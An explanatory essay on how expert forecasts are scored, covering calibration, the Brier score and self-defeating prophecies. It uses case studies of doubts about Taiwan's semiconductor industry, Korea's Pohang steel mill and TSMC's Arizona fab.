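# Expert forecasts that proved wrong, from Taiwan's chips to COVID-19, and what they say about predictions of AI

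## How a forecast is judged right or wrong

Some expert forecasts have failed badly. Experts have called things impossible that other people then did, and they have promised or warned of things that never happened. People who knew the semiconductor business doubted that Taiwan could make advanced chips, which it later did. In early 2020, specialists in infectious disease mostly expected COVID-19 to cause fewer cases and deaths than it did. In disputes about artificial intelligence, people cite such cases against both sceptics and alarmists. Whether a case supports either side depends on exactly what the expert claimed, because different kinds of claim fail in different ways.

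### Four kinds of statement

An impossibility claim holds that something cannot happen, or that a given country, company or method cannot bring it about. A single counterexample refutes it. Confirming it is harder, because a claim without a deadline only remains unrefuted for as long as nobody has done the thing. A factory can make working chips and lose money on every one, so an expert who said "impossible" but meant "it will never be profitable" can be right about what they meant even though their literal claim was false. A doubt is a weaker claim. Success makes the doubter look bad, but it does not contradict someone who privately put the odds at one in five.

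A point forecast gives a single number or date as the expected outcome, with no statement of uncertainty. Almost every point forecast of a quantity is wrong if taken literally, so it is more useful to ask how far off it was, which depends on how the error is measured. Suppose an outbreak kills 300 people after one expert forecast 100 deaths and another forecast 900. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, divide the forecast by the outcome and take the distance from 1, which gives 0.67 for the low forecast and 2 for the high one. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, use the factor by which the forecast missed in either direction, which is 3 for both experts. On McAndrew and Reich's measure, the error for an underestimate can't exceed 1 but the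 error for an overestimate has no limit, so people who raised an alarm will tend to look worse than people who missed by the same factor on the low side.

A probability states how likely an event is. Only 0% and 100% can fail on a single outcome, and experts do sometimes go that far. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, asked specialists each month how many cases they expected in parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For January 2020 the specialists gave no chance at all to 20 or more cases in the health zone of Beni, and Beni reported 22. That was an impossibility claim in numerical form, and it was false. (The method deserves some of the blame. Each specialist spread 20 chips over ranges of case numbers, each chip worth 5%, so anyone who thought the chance was 1% had no chip small enough to express it.)

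A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast between 0% and 100% was right or wrong, even if the forecast was 50%. Some commentators complained that forecasters of the 2024 US presidential election had given up by calling it even. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), answers that bookmakers also quote even odds when they believe two teams are evenly matched. But a forecaster who repeatedly says 50% is wrong if such events happen 80% of the time.

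Forecasters can express uncertainty about a quantity with a prediction interval, a range that they expect to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Even a good forecaster's 75% intervals should miss about one time in four. An interval can also contain the outcome when the estimate in its middle is far off. McAndrew and Reich found that their panel's middle estimate of the coming week's COVID-19 cases was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys, yet the panel's 90% intervals contained the reported figure in all thirteen surveys.

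A conditional projection describes what would follow if given assumptions held, such as no change in policy or behaviour. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, contrast forecasts of "what will happen" with projections of "what would happen if". When a projection misses, the assumptions may not have held, or the model may have computed the wrong consequences from them, and it is impossible to tell which from the size of the miss. Howerton and colleagues therefore checked the assumptions first. They set aside the weeks after a virus variant that no scenario had included became dominant, picked the scenarios closest to what happened in the remaining weeks, and tested the models only on those. This procedure is fair to the modeller, but a projection whose conditions never come about goes untested. Nor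 does the procedure excuse a forecaster who adds a condition only after the miss.

Meteorologists similarly sort their tests by the form of the forecast. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body linked to the World Meteorological Organization, lists separate methods for verifying single-valued forecasts, probabilities and forecasts in words.

### Calibration and the Brier score

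Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In an early check of calibration, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau tabulated a series of 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Rain fell on only about half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but set the probabilities too high.

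The same paper introduced the score that now carries Brier's name. In its usual modern form, the Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. (Brier calculated one square for "rain" and another for "no rain" and added them, so his figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.) If a forecaster gives 3% to an event and it happens, the score is (0.03 − 1)² = 0.94, close to the worst possible. A forecaster who gave the same event 50% scores 0.25. If the event had not happened, the 50% forecast would still have scored 0.25, and the 3% forecast would have scored 0.0009.

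Because the Brier score squares each error, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by announcing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* but announces *q* can expect an average score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified certainties "is fooling nobody but himself". For example, someone who believes 70% but announces 100% to sound decisive should expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21.

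A single score of 0.94 does not show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives 3% to each of 100 unrelated events. About three will happen, and those three forecasts will score 0.94 each. The other 97 will score close to zero, so the average will be about 0.029. A forecaster who says 50% every time never scores 0.94 but averages 0.25, which is far worse. If ten of the events given 3% happen, however, luck is no longer a good explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would see ten or more in fewer than one such run in a thousand.

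A single miss is still some evidence against a forecaster. If one forecaster gave an event a 3% chance and another gave it 30%, its occurrence favours the second by ten to one. Nate Silver defended his model of the 2016 US presidential election on roughly these grounds. In remarks quoted by Big Think, he said the model gave Donald Trump about a 30% chance when others were giving him none.

Judging whether a forecaster is well calibrated takes more forecasts than most experts ever make. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) reports that some simulated forecasters who hedged too much appeared well calibrated until the sample was large enough to show otherwise. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues treat the difficulty of checking calibration as a central problem for forecasts of US presidential elections, which come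 once every four years. Recchia and colleagues asked each person for four ranges, each meant to have a 75% chance of containing the outcome. A perfectly calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four outcomes on average, but would contain two or fewer about a quarter of the time, even if the questions were unrelated.

Another problem is that the questions in such surveys are usually related. A hundred experts who misjudge the death toll of one epidemic have all missed the same outcome, so their errors shouldn't count as a hundred independent failures. A list of famous blunders can't replace a full record of forecasts either, because its compiler selected only forecasts that failed.

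Calibration is also an incomplete test of skill. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are well calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. The scores differ because the Brier score adds a measure of calibration to a measure of how well the forecasts separate occasions with different outcomes.

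A raw Brier score means little without a comparison. In Brier's own illustration, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who knew only this base rate (how often the event occurs) would forecast 30% every day and score 0.21 on the modern scale, while the forecaster in his example scored about 0.095. If it rained on one day in a hundred, the same unskilled method would score about 0.01, so a low score on rare events may reflect their rarity rather than the forecaster's skill.

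### Forecasts that change their own outcome

All of this arithmetic depends on the outcome being independent of the forecast. That is a safe assumption for rain, but people read forecasts about themselves and react. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) drew this contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, pointing out that astronomers' predictions don't change the orbit of Halley's comet. He imagined a solvent bank in 1932 that is ruined when depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true.

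In a footnote he named the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which "so alters human behavior from what would have been its course" that it fails, and he referred readers to his 1936 article for a general statement. Such a prophecy is also called a self-defeating forecast, because it changes behaviour in a way that prevents the predicted outcome.

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century. In *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, he used the example of the biblical prophet Jonah, who announces that Nineveh will fall. The people repent, and the city survives. If Jonah had instead announced that they would repent and escape, they might never have repented. Venn thought the problem came from publishing the prediction, since a prophet who kept quiet could foresee everything correctly. He also saw one way out, which was to make a conditional projection that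 provides for either case.

Venn thought that a forecaster who made an unconditional prediction could not make it accurate by allowing for the public's reaction, because the public would then react to the corrected version. But *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes.

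A formula in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows how this can work in an election where near-certain forecasts keep the favourite's supporters at home. Let *p* be the favourite's chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and *q* the published probability. After publication the chance becomes

0.5*w* + (1 − *w*)*p*, where *w* = 4(*q* − 0.5)²

Publishing a forecast can change the chance of the outcome it predicts. If a favourite has a 90% chance of winning and a forecaster publishes that figure, the chance falls to about 64%, so the forecast is wrong. Publishing 78% instead would lower the chance to about 78%, so that forecast would be right.

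The method depends on people's reactions changing smoothly as the forecast changes. If people ignore every warning below some level and all act at once above it, there may be no number the forecaster can publish that will come true. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics consider smooth reactions socially unrealistic and conclude that the 1954 result rarely applies.

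A self-defeating forecast is hard to recognise, even in hindsight. Suppose officials warn of 100,000 deaths and 10,000 people die. The danger may have been real and the warning may have led people to avert most of it, or the danger may always have been small and the officials misjudged it. The forecast and the death toll are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened without the warning, which nobody observes. Merton remarked that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will point to events as proof of having been right all along. Someone whose warning fails can just as easily claim that it prevented the harm, whether or not it did.

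A forecaster who says a forecast missed because people heeded it needs evidence that the forecast caused them to change their behaviour, early enough and by enough to account for the gap. If they would have stayed at home anyway once they saw the hospitals fill, the forecaster should have allowed for that, and the miss is an error. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast, so the best available substitute is a comparison. Merton used one to examine the claim that American unions had to exclude Black workers because those workers broke strikes. In industries where unions had admitted them, Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared. For a warning, the equivalent comparison is with a place that faced the same threat and did little about it.

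### Experts, panels and models

An expert, in a sense broad enough for both chips and epidemics, is someone whose training or work is in the field of the forecast. Researchers use different criteria. McAndrew and Reich required experts to have spent a substantial part of their career building or interpreting models of infectious disease. Recchia and colleagues selected experts by occupation and recruited them through social media. Their 140 British experts included 65 statisticians and one virologist, and they warn that such a sample differs from the much smaller group of scientists who advise governments directly. None of these definitions requires a record of accurate forecasts, whereas superforecasters qualify solely because their past forecasts in scored tournaments were among the most accurate.

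A panel forecast combines the forecasts of several people. McAndrew and Reich averaged their experts' probability distributions with equal weights, a method called a linear pool. Disagreement among the members widens the pooled range, so it can be wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty even when each member is too confident. The pooled forecast was rarely the most accurate on a given question, but it was more consistently accurate than any individual expert's.

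A model computes its forecast from data and explicit assumptions. Munday and colleagues ran two models alongside their Ebola specialists. The models used recent case reports, population sizes and the location of the health zones, while the specialists could also use what they knew about armed conflict and which areas response teams could reach. On the Brier score, the average of all the specialists did about as well as the models, though individual specialists' scores varied widely. The models tended to be better at ranking areas by risk.

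Expert judgement and model forecasts are hard to separate in practice, because experts read model output and modellers choose the assumptions. A figure that "experts predicted" in a headline may come from one professor's remark, a panel's middle estimate or one of several scenarios in a model run, and an error would count against a different party in each case.

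## Taiwan and the doubt that it could make chips

A limited search found no document from the 1970s in which an expert said that precision high-technology manufacturing was impossible in Taiwan. In the strongest version of the Taiwan story, experts said this and Taiwan's factories later proved them wrong. The evidence for that version is mainly what participants remembered decades later, when they already knew that they had succeeded.

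The closest match comes from Ding-Hua Hu, who directed the government project that brought chipmaking technology to Taiwan. In an interview for the Computer History Museum's oral history series *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011), he recalled that a few people at the National Science Council with a background at IBM said it was impossible for his team to succeed with CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), a way of building low-power circuits, because even IBM couldn't do it. As Hu remembered it, their claim was about that one process. Others told him that any technology would do, since Taiwan was starting from nothing.

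Robert Tsao ran United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), which grew out of Hu's project. In the same series, he told the Computer History Museum that foreign experts who visited UMC in its early years expected it to fail. It had too little capital, and its process made features of 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) when the industry had reached 2.5. Smaller features let a manufacturer fit more circuitry on a chip, so UMC was at a serious disadvantage. The visitors' forecast was only about UMC, and it was wrong because the company survived.

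Taiwan's economy in the early 1970s gave people reason to doubt that it could make chips. According to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*, income per head in 1973 was about $8,000 in today's terms, similar to that of Nicaragua or Bangladesh now, and "Made in Taiwan" meant cheap goods. Foreign electronics firms had factories on the island, but used them for labour-intensive work. *Human Circuits in Cold War Taiwan* (Chiu, 2026) describes young women at one American-owned plant who worked twelve-hour shifts with toxic solvents while martial law kept them from organising. Thousands of these workers later developed cancer. Two local companies had tried to make semiconductors, with disappointing results, and Hu said that nobody expected anything of the industry after that.

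Still, Taiwanese engineers had made working semiconductor devices before the 1970s. Chun-yen Chang, an engineer who directed the semiconductor laboratory at National Chiao Tung University, told the Computer History Museum that his group made its first silicon transistor in May 1965, with equipment it had built by hand. One of the two disappointing companies used the laboratory's methods, and by his account more than 99% of its transistors worked. He blamed its troubles on management. Making integrated circuits, which combine many transistors on one chip, at a competitive price was much harder, and nobody in Taiwan had done it.

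### Objections that were not forecasts of failure

Historians have better evidence of a different objection. Huang reports in *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* that some Taiwanese technocrats and Chinese-American engineers criticised the plan for a state-funded factory that would sell its chips. They thought government and research institutes should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing and sales to others. They could hold this view and still expect the factory to work, so its success did not prove them wrong. Part of their worry was justified, because by the early 1980s the state's factory was competing for business with UMC, the private company it was supposed to help.

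Many American chip companies also declined to sell Taiwan their technology. Chintay Shih, who led the engineers sent to the United States to learn manufacturing, told the Computer History Museum that the project had issued 28 requests for proposals. (Hu put the number of companies at thirty-odd.) Shih said such companies usually sold a finished process and sent someone over if it broke down. The Taiwanese also wanted them to train dozens of engineers, and many of the companies ignored that part of the request. Those that declined may have found the contract too much trouble, which doesn't show that they expected Taiwan to fail.

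Price was an obstacle too. Hu recalled that Fairchild, an American chipmaker, wanted $12 million in royalties, about as much as his entire budget. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) first asked for $7.5 million but settled for about $3 million.

### From the RCA licence to UMC

Engineers from American companies had been discussing integrated circuits at seminars in Taiwan since 1970, four years before the breakfast at which the government is usually said to have made its decision. The economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, hosted that breakfast in a Taipei noodle restaurant in 1974, and his guests included Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer at RCA. The men already knew one another well, and Hu thought that people had made a legend of the meal.

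The government gave the job to the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a new applied research laboratory. On 5 March 1976, ITRI signed the licence agreement with RCA for a 7.5-micron process, which was not the newest available. The budget was NT$489 million over four years, about US$12 million at the time. Shih compared the yearly spending with the cost of one kilometre of the motorway Taiwan was then building.

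ITRI recruited more than 30 young engineers and sent them, starting with a group of 19, to four RCA sites in the United States. They learned to design, manufacture, test and package chips. Hu recalled that experienced staff at RCA's factories first worked alongside the trainees and later left them to run the night shifts. Meanwhile, another group built a pilot plant in Taiwan, which by the end of 1977 was making chips for electronic watches and musical greeting cards.

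The plant's yield, the share of its chips that worked, passed 70%. Huang says this was higher than the yield at RCA's own American factories. Chun-yen Chang, who served on the committee that chose RCA, remembered that RCA had guaranteed only 17% and that the result surprised the company's staff.

The 17% was a guarantee rather than a failed forecast, and a seller guarantees only what it is nearly certain to deliver. Hu confirmed that the guarantee was very low and added that RCA believed the plant could reach 80%. If he remembered correctly, RCA's engineers had a good idea of what the Taiwanese could do. Tsao attributed the high yield to new machines, a low initial target, and the project's decision to put engineers with Princeton doctorates to work in a factory.

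By 1980 the plant had shown that Taiwan could make simple chips competitively. Hu used a year of production figures to estimate that a commercial version could earn a net profit of more than 21%, and took the estimate to the economics ministry. But Shih recalled that most companies the government approached refused to take part in UMC, some dropped out halfway, and many of those still interested would take no more than 15%. The government had to persuade investors, including some with state connections, before UMC could start.

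UMC also had some luck. It began production in 1982 and expected to lose money that year. In 1983, by Tsao's figures, Taiwan's telephone exports jumped from 4 million sets to 24 million, after Americans gained the right to buy their own telephones instead of getting them from the telephone company. UMC made a chip that dialled the number, and when American and Japanese suppliers could not keep up with demand, it filled the gap and made a large profit. The next year exports fell to 6 million. A forecaster who had assessed UMC's technology and capital correctly could still have failed to predict the 1983 profit.

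### A foundry without customers

A second doubt was more about the market than about Taiwan's engineers. Its best-known source is Morris Chang (not Chun-yen Chang), who founded the company that people doubted. He had run the semiconductor business of Texas Instruments, then the largest maker of integrated circuits, and moved to Taiwan in 1985 to become president of ITRI. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), he says that within weeks K. T. Li, a minister who promoted technology, gave him about four days to plan a new chip company.

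Chang looked for strengths that such a company could build on and found only one potential strength, manufacturing. Taiwan was weak in research, chip design, sales and intellectual property. He therefore proposed a foundry, a company that makes only chips designed by others. He called it "the least evil choice" because it could avoid most of Taiwan's weaknesses.

The industry received the idea very poorly. At the time, almost every chip company designed its own products and made them in its own factories, and Shih recalled that American executives thought a company could not survive any other way. "Fabless" companies, which design chips but have no factory, barely existed. That left the big manufacturers, such as Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, and Chang explained why they would be bad customers. They would send orders to a foundry when they were short of capacity, but stop as soon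 as they had expanded their own factories. Any product they no longer wanted to make themselves was probably losing money, and a foundry that took it over might lose money too.

This was a reasonable argument, and companies acted on it. Morris Chang invited more than a dozen chip companies to invest, and only the Dutch firm Philips accepted. Philips first wanted half of the company and ended up with 27.5%. The other companies' refusals are better evidence of doubt than the refusals to license technology in the 1970s, because this time the companies were turning down a share of any profits. The Taiwanese government also had doubts. According to Chun-yen Chang, the premier would not approve the company until a foreign firm had joined.

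Some leading experts, however, liked the foundry idea, and the evidence for this does date from the time. During his interview, Hu produced the text of a 1979 lecture by Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, who argued that one factory could serve many small design firms as a printing press serves many authors. Hu also had a consulting firm's July 1980 newsletter, in which the writer of an item headed "Silicon Foundry" was pleased that Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, had endorsed the concept. Mead's and Moore's support makes it hard to say that "the experts" rejected the idea, although neither man was predicting that a Taiwanese foundry would prosper.

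Morris Chang may once have been a doubter himself. Tsao claimed that he proposed a foundry in 1984, and that when Li asked Chang for advice, Chang wrote back that the plan was unworkable and that Taiwan should make memory chips. Hu, however, recalled that Chang only wondered why UMC was not more ambitious about memory, and that Tsao had in mind a foundry for a select group of client companies. Tsao later competed with Chang for customers, which is a reason to be cautious about his version.

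The government and its partners founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987, and for four years the sceptics looked right. TSMC lost money in 1987 and again in 1990. As the sceptics had predicted, its orders came mostly from big companies outsourcing their surplus production. The few fabless firms tended to use Japanese manufacturers, whose technology they trusted more. TSMC also had help that a purely commercial venture would have lacked. Tsao said that it paid only $2 million to rent a factory that had cost the state $100 million, and that ITRI also gave it $7 million, so its first three and a half years were effectively free.

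In Chang's account, fewer than a hundred fabless companies existed before 1991 as possible customers, most of them struggling, and by 2007 there were close to a thousand. TSMC grew with them and made a profit every year from 1991 until he gave the interview. An investor who declined in 1986 because the market would be poor until 1990 would have been right. It took at least five years to show that investors who thought the market would never come were wrong.

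### What the doubters had right, and where they went wrong

The doubters were largely right about Taiwan's starting point. Chang estimated that RCA's technology was about a generation behind the best when ITRI licensed it, and that ITRI then fell another generation and a half behind. So when TSMC opened in 1987, it started two and a half generations behind the leaders. Chang himself later doubted that factories in the United States could make chips competitively.

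They mistakenly treated that starting point as permanent. Extrapolating the trend would have made them even more pessimistic, because the gap had widened from one generation to two and a half in the twelve or so years to 1987. To do better, they had to ask why it was widening. According to Chang, ITRI had no real commercial business and could not keep pace with companies that did. If he was right, a successful company could reverse the trend, because its sales would pay for new equipment and its customers would demand better chips. Shih attributed Taiwan's later progress to its heavy investment in semiconductors in the 1990s, when many big Japanese companies were holding back.

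The former IBM employees in Hu's story made a simpler version of the same mistake. They reasoned that if IBM couldn't make CMOS work, Taiwan had no chance. IBM's failure was evidence that the process was difficult. But RCA was already making CMOS chips, which was better evidence that people could learn the process, and it was willing to teach others.

The argument about the market failed for another reason. The number of customers depended partly on whether a foundry existed. At Texas Instruments and later at General Instrument, Chang had seen many designers who wanted to start their own companies but could not, because nobody would lend them enough to build a factory. If they could pay someone else to make their chips, they would need far less money. Counting fabless companies in 1985 was therefore a poor way to measure demand.

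The belief that there was no market could also have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, like the run on Merton's solvent bank. If every investor had acted on it, there would have been no foundry and few fabless companies, which would have seemed like good evidence that the investors were right.

But TSMC did not create its market alone. Mead's methods let people who knew little about manufacturing design chips, and American universities taught those methods with support from the Defense Department's research agency. Japanese companies were already making chips for fabless firms. Many of those firms might have emerged without TSMC, either more slowly or with another supplier, but we can't know how many.

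TSMC's success also doesn't make foundries a good bet in general. Chang cited an analyst's calculation from around 2005 that TSMC had earned 110% of the accumulated profit of all companies that were purely foundries, which means the others together had lost money. Someone who predicted that a typical foundry would struggle would have had a decent record, with TSMC as the one huge exception. An investor who gave TSMC only a one-in-ten chance of success in 1986 may have been well calibrated.

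### Did the planners foresee it?

The executives interviewed in the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?* agreed that Taiwan would have no semiconductor industry without the government's direction in the 1970s. They may well be right, since the government paid for the training and the factories when private investors would not. But neither that support nor the doubters' error shows that Taiwan's planners predicted what the industry would become.

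The planners got some important things right. According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, Sun and Pan concluded in the early 1970s that Taiwan should develop a semiconductor industry, that it would need American technology, and that it could draw on Chinese engineers who worked for American companies. The planners also insisted on training when many sellers offered only a finished process, and the engineers they trained went on to run much of the industry.

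However, they wanted only chips for watches and less dependence on imported components. Hu recalled an early plan for a laboratory that would process 500 wafers (silicon discs that each yield many chips) a week. He pushed for a factory instead and got one that could process 4,000, although the original approval did not cover it.

Pan's advisers recommended CMOS for a narrow reason, that watches need chips that use little power. The choice looks prophetic now because CMOS later became the industry's main process. Shih remembered that most engineers then considered a different process, NMOS, to be the mainstream. The Taiwanese pressed RCA to supply NMOS as well, but RCA gave up on it partway through the project, and the Taiwanese asked for something else to make up for the loss. If RCA's NMOS had been better, Taiwan might have put more of its effort into it.

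Other decisions were responses to unforeseen problems. Hu had intended to turn the pilot plant into a private company, and picked a site at the edge of ITRI's grounds for that reason. He then discovered that the government could not legally transfer its property, so UMC had to start as a new company with a new factory. Hu said "Don't mythologize" about the admiration this arrangement later attracted.

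TSMC also solved an immediate budget problem. In 1985, a terrible year for the chip business, four companies and a National Science Council project all wanted public money for factories, and the economics ministry could support only one. A foundry could make chips for all of them. When Chang presented the idea to the cabinet that September, the cabinet's secretary general asked whether Taiwan needed to make the most complex kind of chip. Chang said it didn't. Li disagreed because he thought Taiwan's computer industry would depend on such chips. Chang also said that he never foresaw the rise of the fabless companies on which his plan depended and "only hoped for it."

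The planners' other choices are the best test of their foresight. In the early 1980s, while it was funding ITRI's work on chips, the government followed a foreign adviser's recommendation and also paid the institute to develop computer peripherals, including disk drives and printers. Shih said these projects failed. Singapore took the disk-drive business, and a change in technology made the printers obsolete. People remember the chips because they succeeded, which makes the planners look more far-sighted than they were.

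Chang's assessment of Taiwan's strengths in 1985 has proved more accurate than most of the forecasts. Design is no longer the weakness he described, but it still contributes less to Taiwan's success than manufacturing does. According to Huang, Taiwanese companies had 18% of the chip-design market in 2022, while American companies had 63%. Chiu, citing the US International Trade Administration, reports that Taiwan now makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips and earns over 60% of all foundry revenue.

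## The same doubt about Korean steel, American fabs and Chinese chips

Taiwan's success alone can't show how often such doubts are wrong. South Korea's steel industry also succeeded, but its doubters are easier to identify. In the 1960s the World Bank twice objected to Korean plans for an integrated steel mill, which makes iron from ore and turns it into finished steel on one site.

### The mill that the World Bank rejected

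The first plan, in the early 1960s, was for a mill to make 300,000 tons a year. The Korea Times (2011) reports that the World Bank and other international bodies thought Koreans could not master the technology and would not need that much steel. Korea instead built several small plants that melted scrap in electric furnaces.

In 1967 the government signed a contract for a 600,000-ton mill with a consortium of seven American and European companies, and the Bank objected again. *Case Study of POSCO* (Lee and Lee, 2009) dates the Bank's report to 1968 and says it called the plan premature. According to the case study, a competitive mill needed advanced technology, a lot of capital, a large home market, and access to iron ore and coal, and Korea had none of these.

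*浦項製鉄所建設における日本からの技術学習* (Abe, 2025), a Japanese study of how Korea learned to build the mill, cites a March 1969 report in which the Bank made a more specific objection. The Bank argued that the mill's steel would inevitably cost much more than steel on the world market, so Korea should postpone construction.

Abe's account suggests that the Bank was right about the plan it reviewed. New blast furnaces elsewhere could each make at least a million tons a year, and many could make two million. The consortium's planned mill had no equipment to prepare the low-grade Korean ore it would use. It also had no coke ovens, so it would have had to import all its coke and do without the oven gas that other mills used for energy. In 1968 Japanese advisers found more than a hundred problems in the draft design. The Koreans raised the most serious ones with the consortium, but the planned loan was too small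 to fix them.

After the Bank's report, foreign aid agencies became reluctant to lend and the consortium withdrew. Korea turned to Japan, which had agreed in 1965 to give it $300 million and lend it $200 million over ten years as part of a settlement after colonial rule. Lee and Lee estimate that Korea diverted about $100 million of this to the mill. A Korean committee redesigned the project in less than two months, raising its capacity to 1.03 million tons and adding coke ovens, an ore-preparation plant and a better rolling mill. The presidents of three Japanese steelmakers found faults in the new plan but thought it made economic sense.

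Nobody ever built the mill that the Bank judged in 1969. The Bank's forecast of high prices assumed the consortium's design, so the success of a different mill can't refute it. The Bank may even have saved Korea from a bad investment by discouraging lenders.

The mill that Korea did build, at Pohang, opened in July 1973. Lee and Lee report that it ran at 44.5% of its capacity that year and 114% the next. Its owner, POSCO, made a profit every year from 1973 until they wrote in 2009, while selling steel in Korea for 10 to 20% less than imports. Low wages helped, since labour cost $7.06 per ton of steel in 1973, against $23.83 in Japan. The state helped too. It gave POSCO cheap loans and tax breaks, and cut its rail costs by 40% and its port costs by half. These results show that Koreans could run such a mill well, but they don't show that it would have made money without help. (Admirers wrote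 much of the company's history. Kang, in *The POSCO Industries*, calls one account "laudatory" and says that it plays down or ignores the politics behind POSCO's founding.)

The early doubt about Korean ability was therefore wrong, though the doubt about demand may have been right at the time. Korea's lack of ore and coal mattered little, because Pohang had a port for large ships and could import both, as Japan's coastal mills already did. The World Bank later changed its position. Its paper on the country's industry, *Korea*, recommended expanding Pohang and discouraging new electric arc furnaces, the kind of plant Korea had built when its first plan failed.

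### Steel projects that justified the doubts

The consortium had modelled its design on mills in other developing countries, including Turkey, and the Turkish mills did disappoint. Abe summarises a 1991 study by Szyliowicz, who found that Turkey bought a series of complete plants from abroad between the late 1950s and the early 1970s. Turkey learned to operate the plants, but its engineers did not learn to design or build them. Every expansion again needed foreign technology and capital, and efficiency failed to improve. Turkey could make steel, but anyone who doubted that it would build a competitive industry this way would have been right. Abe names nobody who predicted this.

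In 1964, Korean planners proposed two large steelworks, one on each coast. According to *한국 산업정책의 형성* (2004), a study of Korean steel policy in the 1960s, the planners had not forecast demand properly, did not fully understand how much costs depended on scale, and had no adequate system for supervising how companies spent foreign loans. The state promoted Incheon Steel, which soon fell into serious financial trouble. A forecaster who judged Korea by Incheon would have expected Pohang to fail, but Abe's list of the engineers who planned Pohang includes three who had worked at Incheon Steel, one of whom led the work on the equipment plan.

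Abe thinks Pohang did better because of how the Koreans learned. None of POSCO's founding staff had seen an integrated mill. Fuji Steel in Japan gave Korean trainees desks next to its plant managers and let them attend the managers' daily meetings. POSCO also kept control of construction instead of paying a foreign company to deliver a finished mill, partly because it believed that demanding one had overburdened the consortium. The Taiwanese had insisted on training for their chip project for similar reasons. How a country learns is a better thing for a forecaster to examine than its starting point, although a handful of cases chosen in hindsight can't show how reliable it is.

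### TSMC in Arizona

In April 2022, 35 years after founding TSMC, Morris Chang said on the Brookings Institution's podcast *Vying for Talent* (2022) that the American effort to make more chips at home was an "exercise in futility". His two main reasons were a shortage of manufacturing talent and high costs, according to Wang's *US' chip bid 'futile,' Morris Chang says*. TSMC had experienced both at the chip factory, or fab, it already owned in Oregon. Chang said TSMC had been "naive" to expect costs there to be similar to Taiwan's. They were about 50% higher, according to ITPro's *TSMC founder brands Intel's US expansion plans an 'exercise in futility'*. PC Gamer's *TSMC founder Morris Chang believes US based chip production will be an* reports that he also thought tens of billions of dollars in subsidies would not be enough.

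The Oregon factory was making chips, so Chang was not saying that Americans couldn't make them. Others can check his 50% figure, but "futility" is harder to test because he gave no date and did not define success.

TSMC's first factory in Arizona began mass production in the last quarter of 2024. It made a profit of NT$16.14 billion (US$514 million) in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). 何 (2026), in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*, puts its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at more than NT$40 billion and its profit at just under NT$19 billion. That revenue was about 3% of TSMC's total. By December 2026, the factory was supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to the headline of AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

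Public evidence on yield is weaker. Yeh Chun-hsien, the head of Taiwan's National Development Council, visited the site in May 2026. He told reporters that the smooth trial run had surprised TSMC, but Focus Taiwan's report of his remarks contains no yield figure.

These profits don't show that Chang was wrong about costs. In the second quarter of 2025, Arizona brought in about 2% of TSMC's revenue but only 1% of its profit, so it was about half as profitable as the company overall. By early 2026 both shares had passed 3%, which suggests that the gap had narrowed. But a factory with higher costs can earn good profits if its customers pay more for American chips, or if demand for AI chips keeps it full. UMC's first big profit in Taiwan also owed a lot to a sudden rise in demand. Industry sources were still complaining of high costs in January 2026, according to *TSMC планирует построить 12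 фабов в Аризоне* (2026), a report on the Russian trade site MForum.ru. The report also describes a power cut at a gas supplier in the third quarter of 2025 that stopped production for several hours, ruined thousands of wafers and cut the factory's quarterly profit by 99%.

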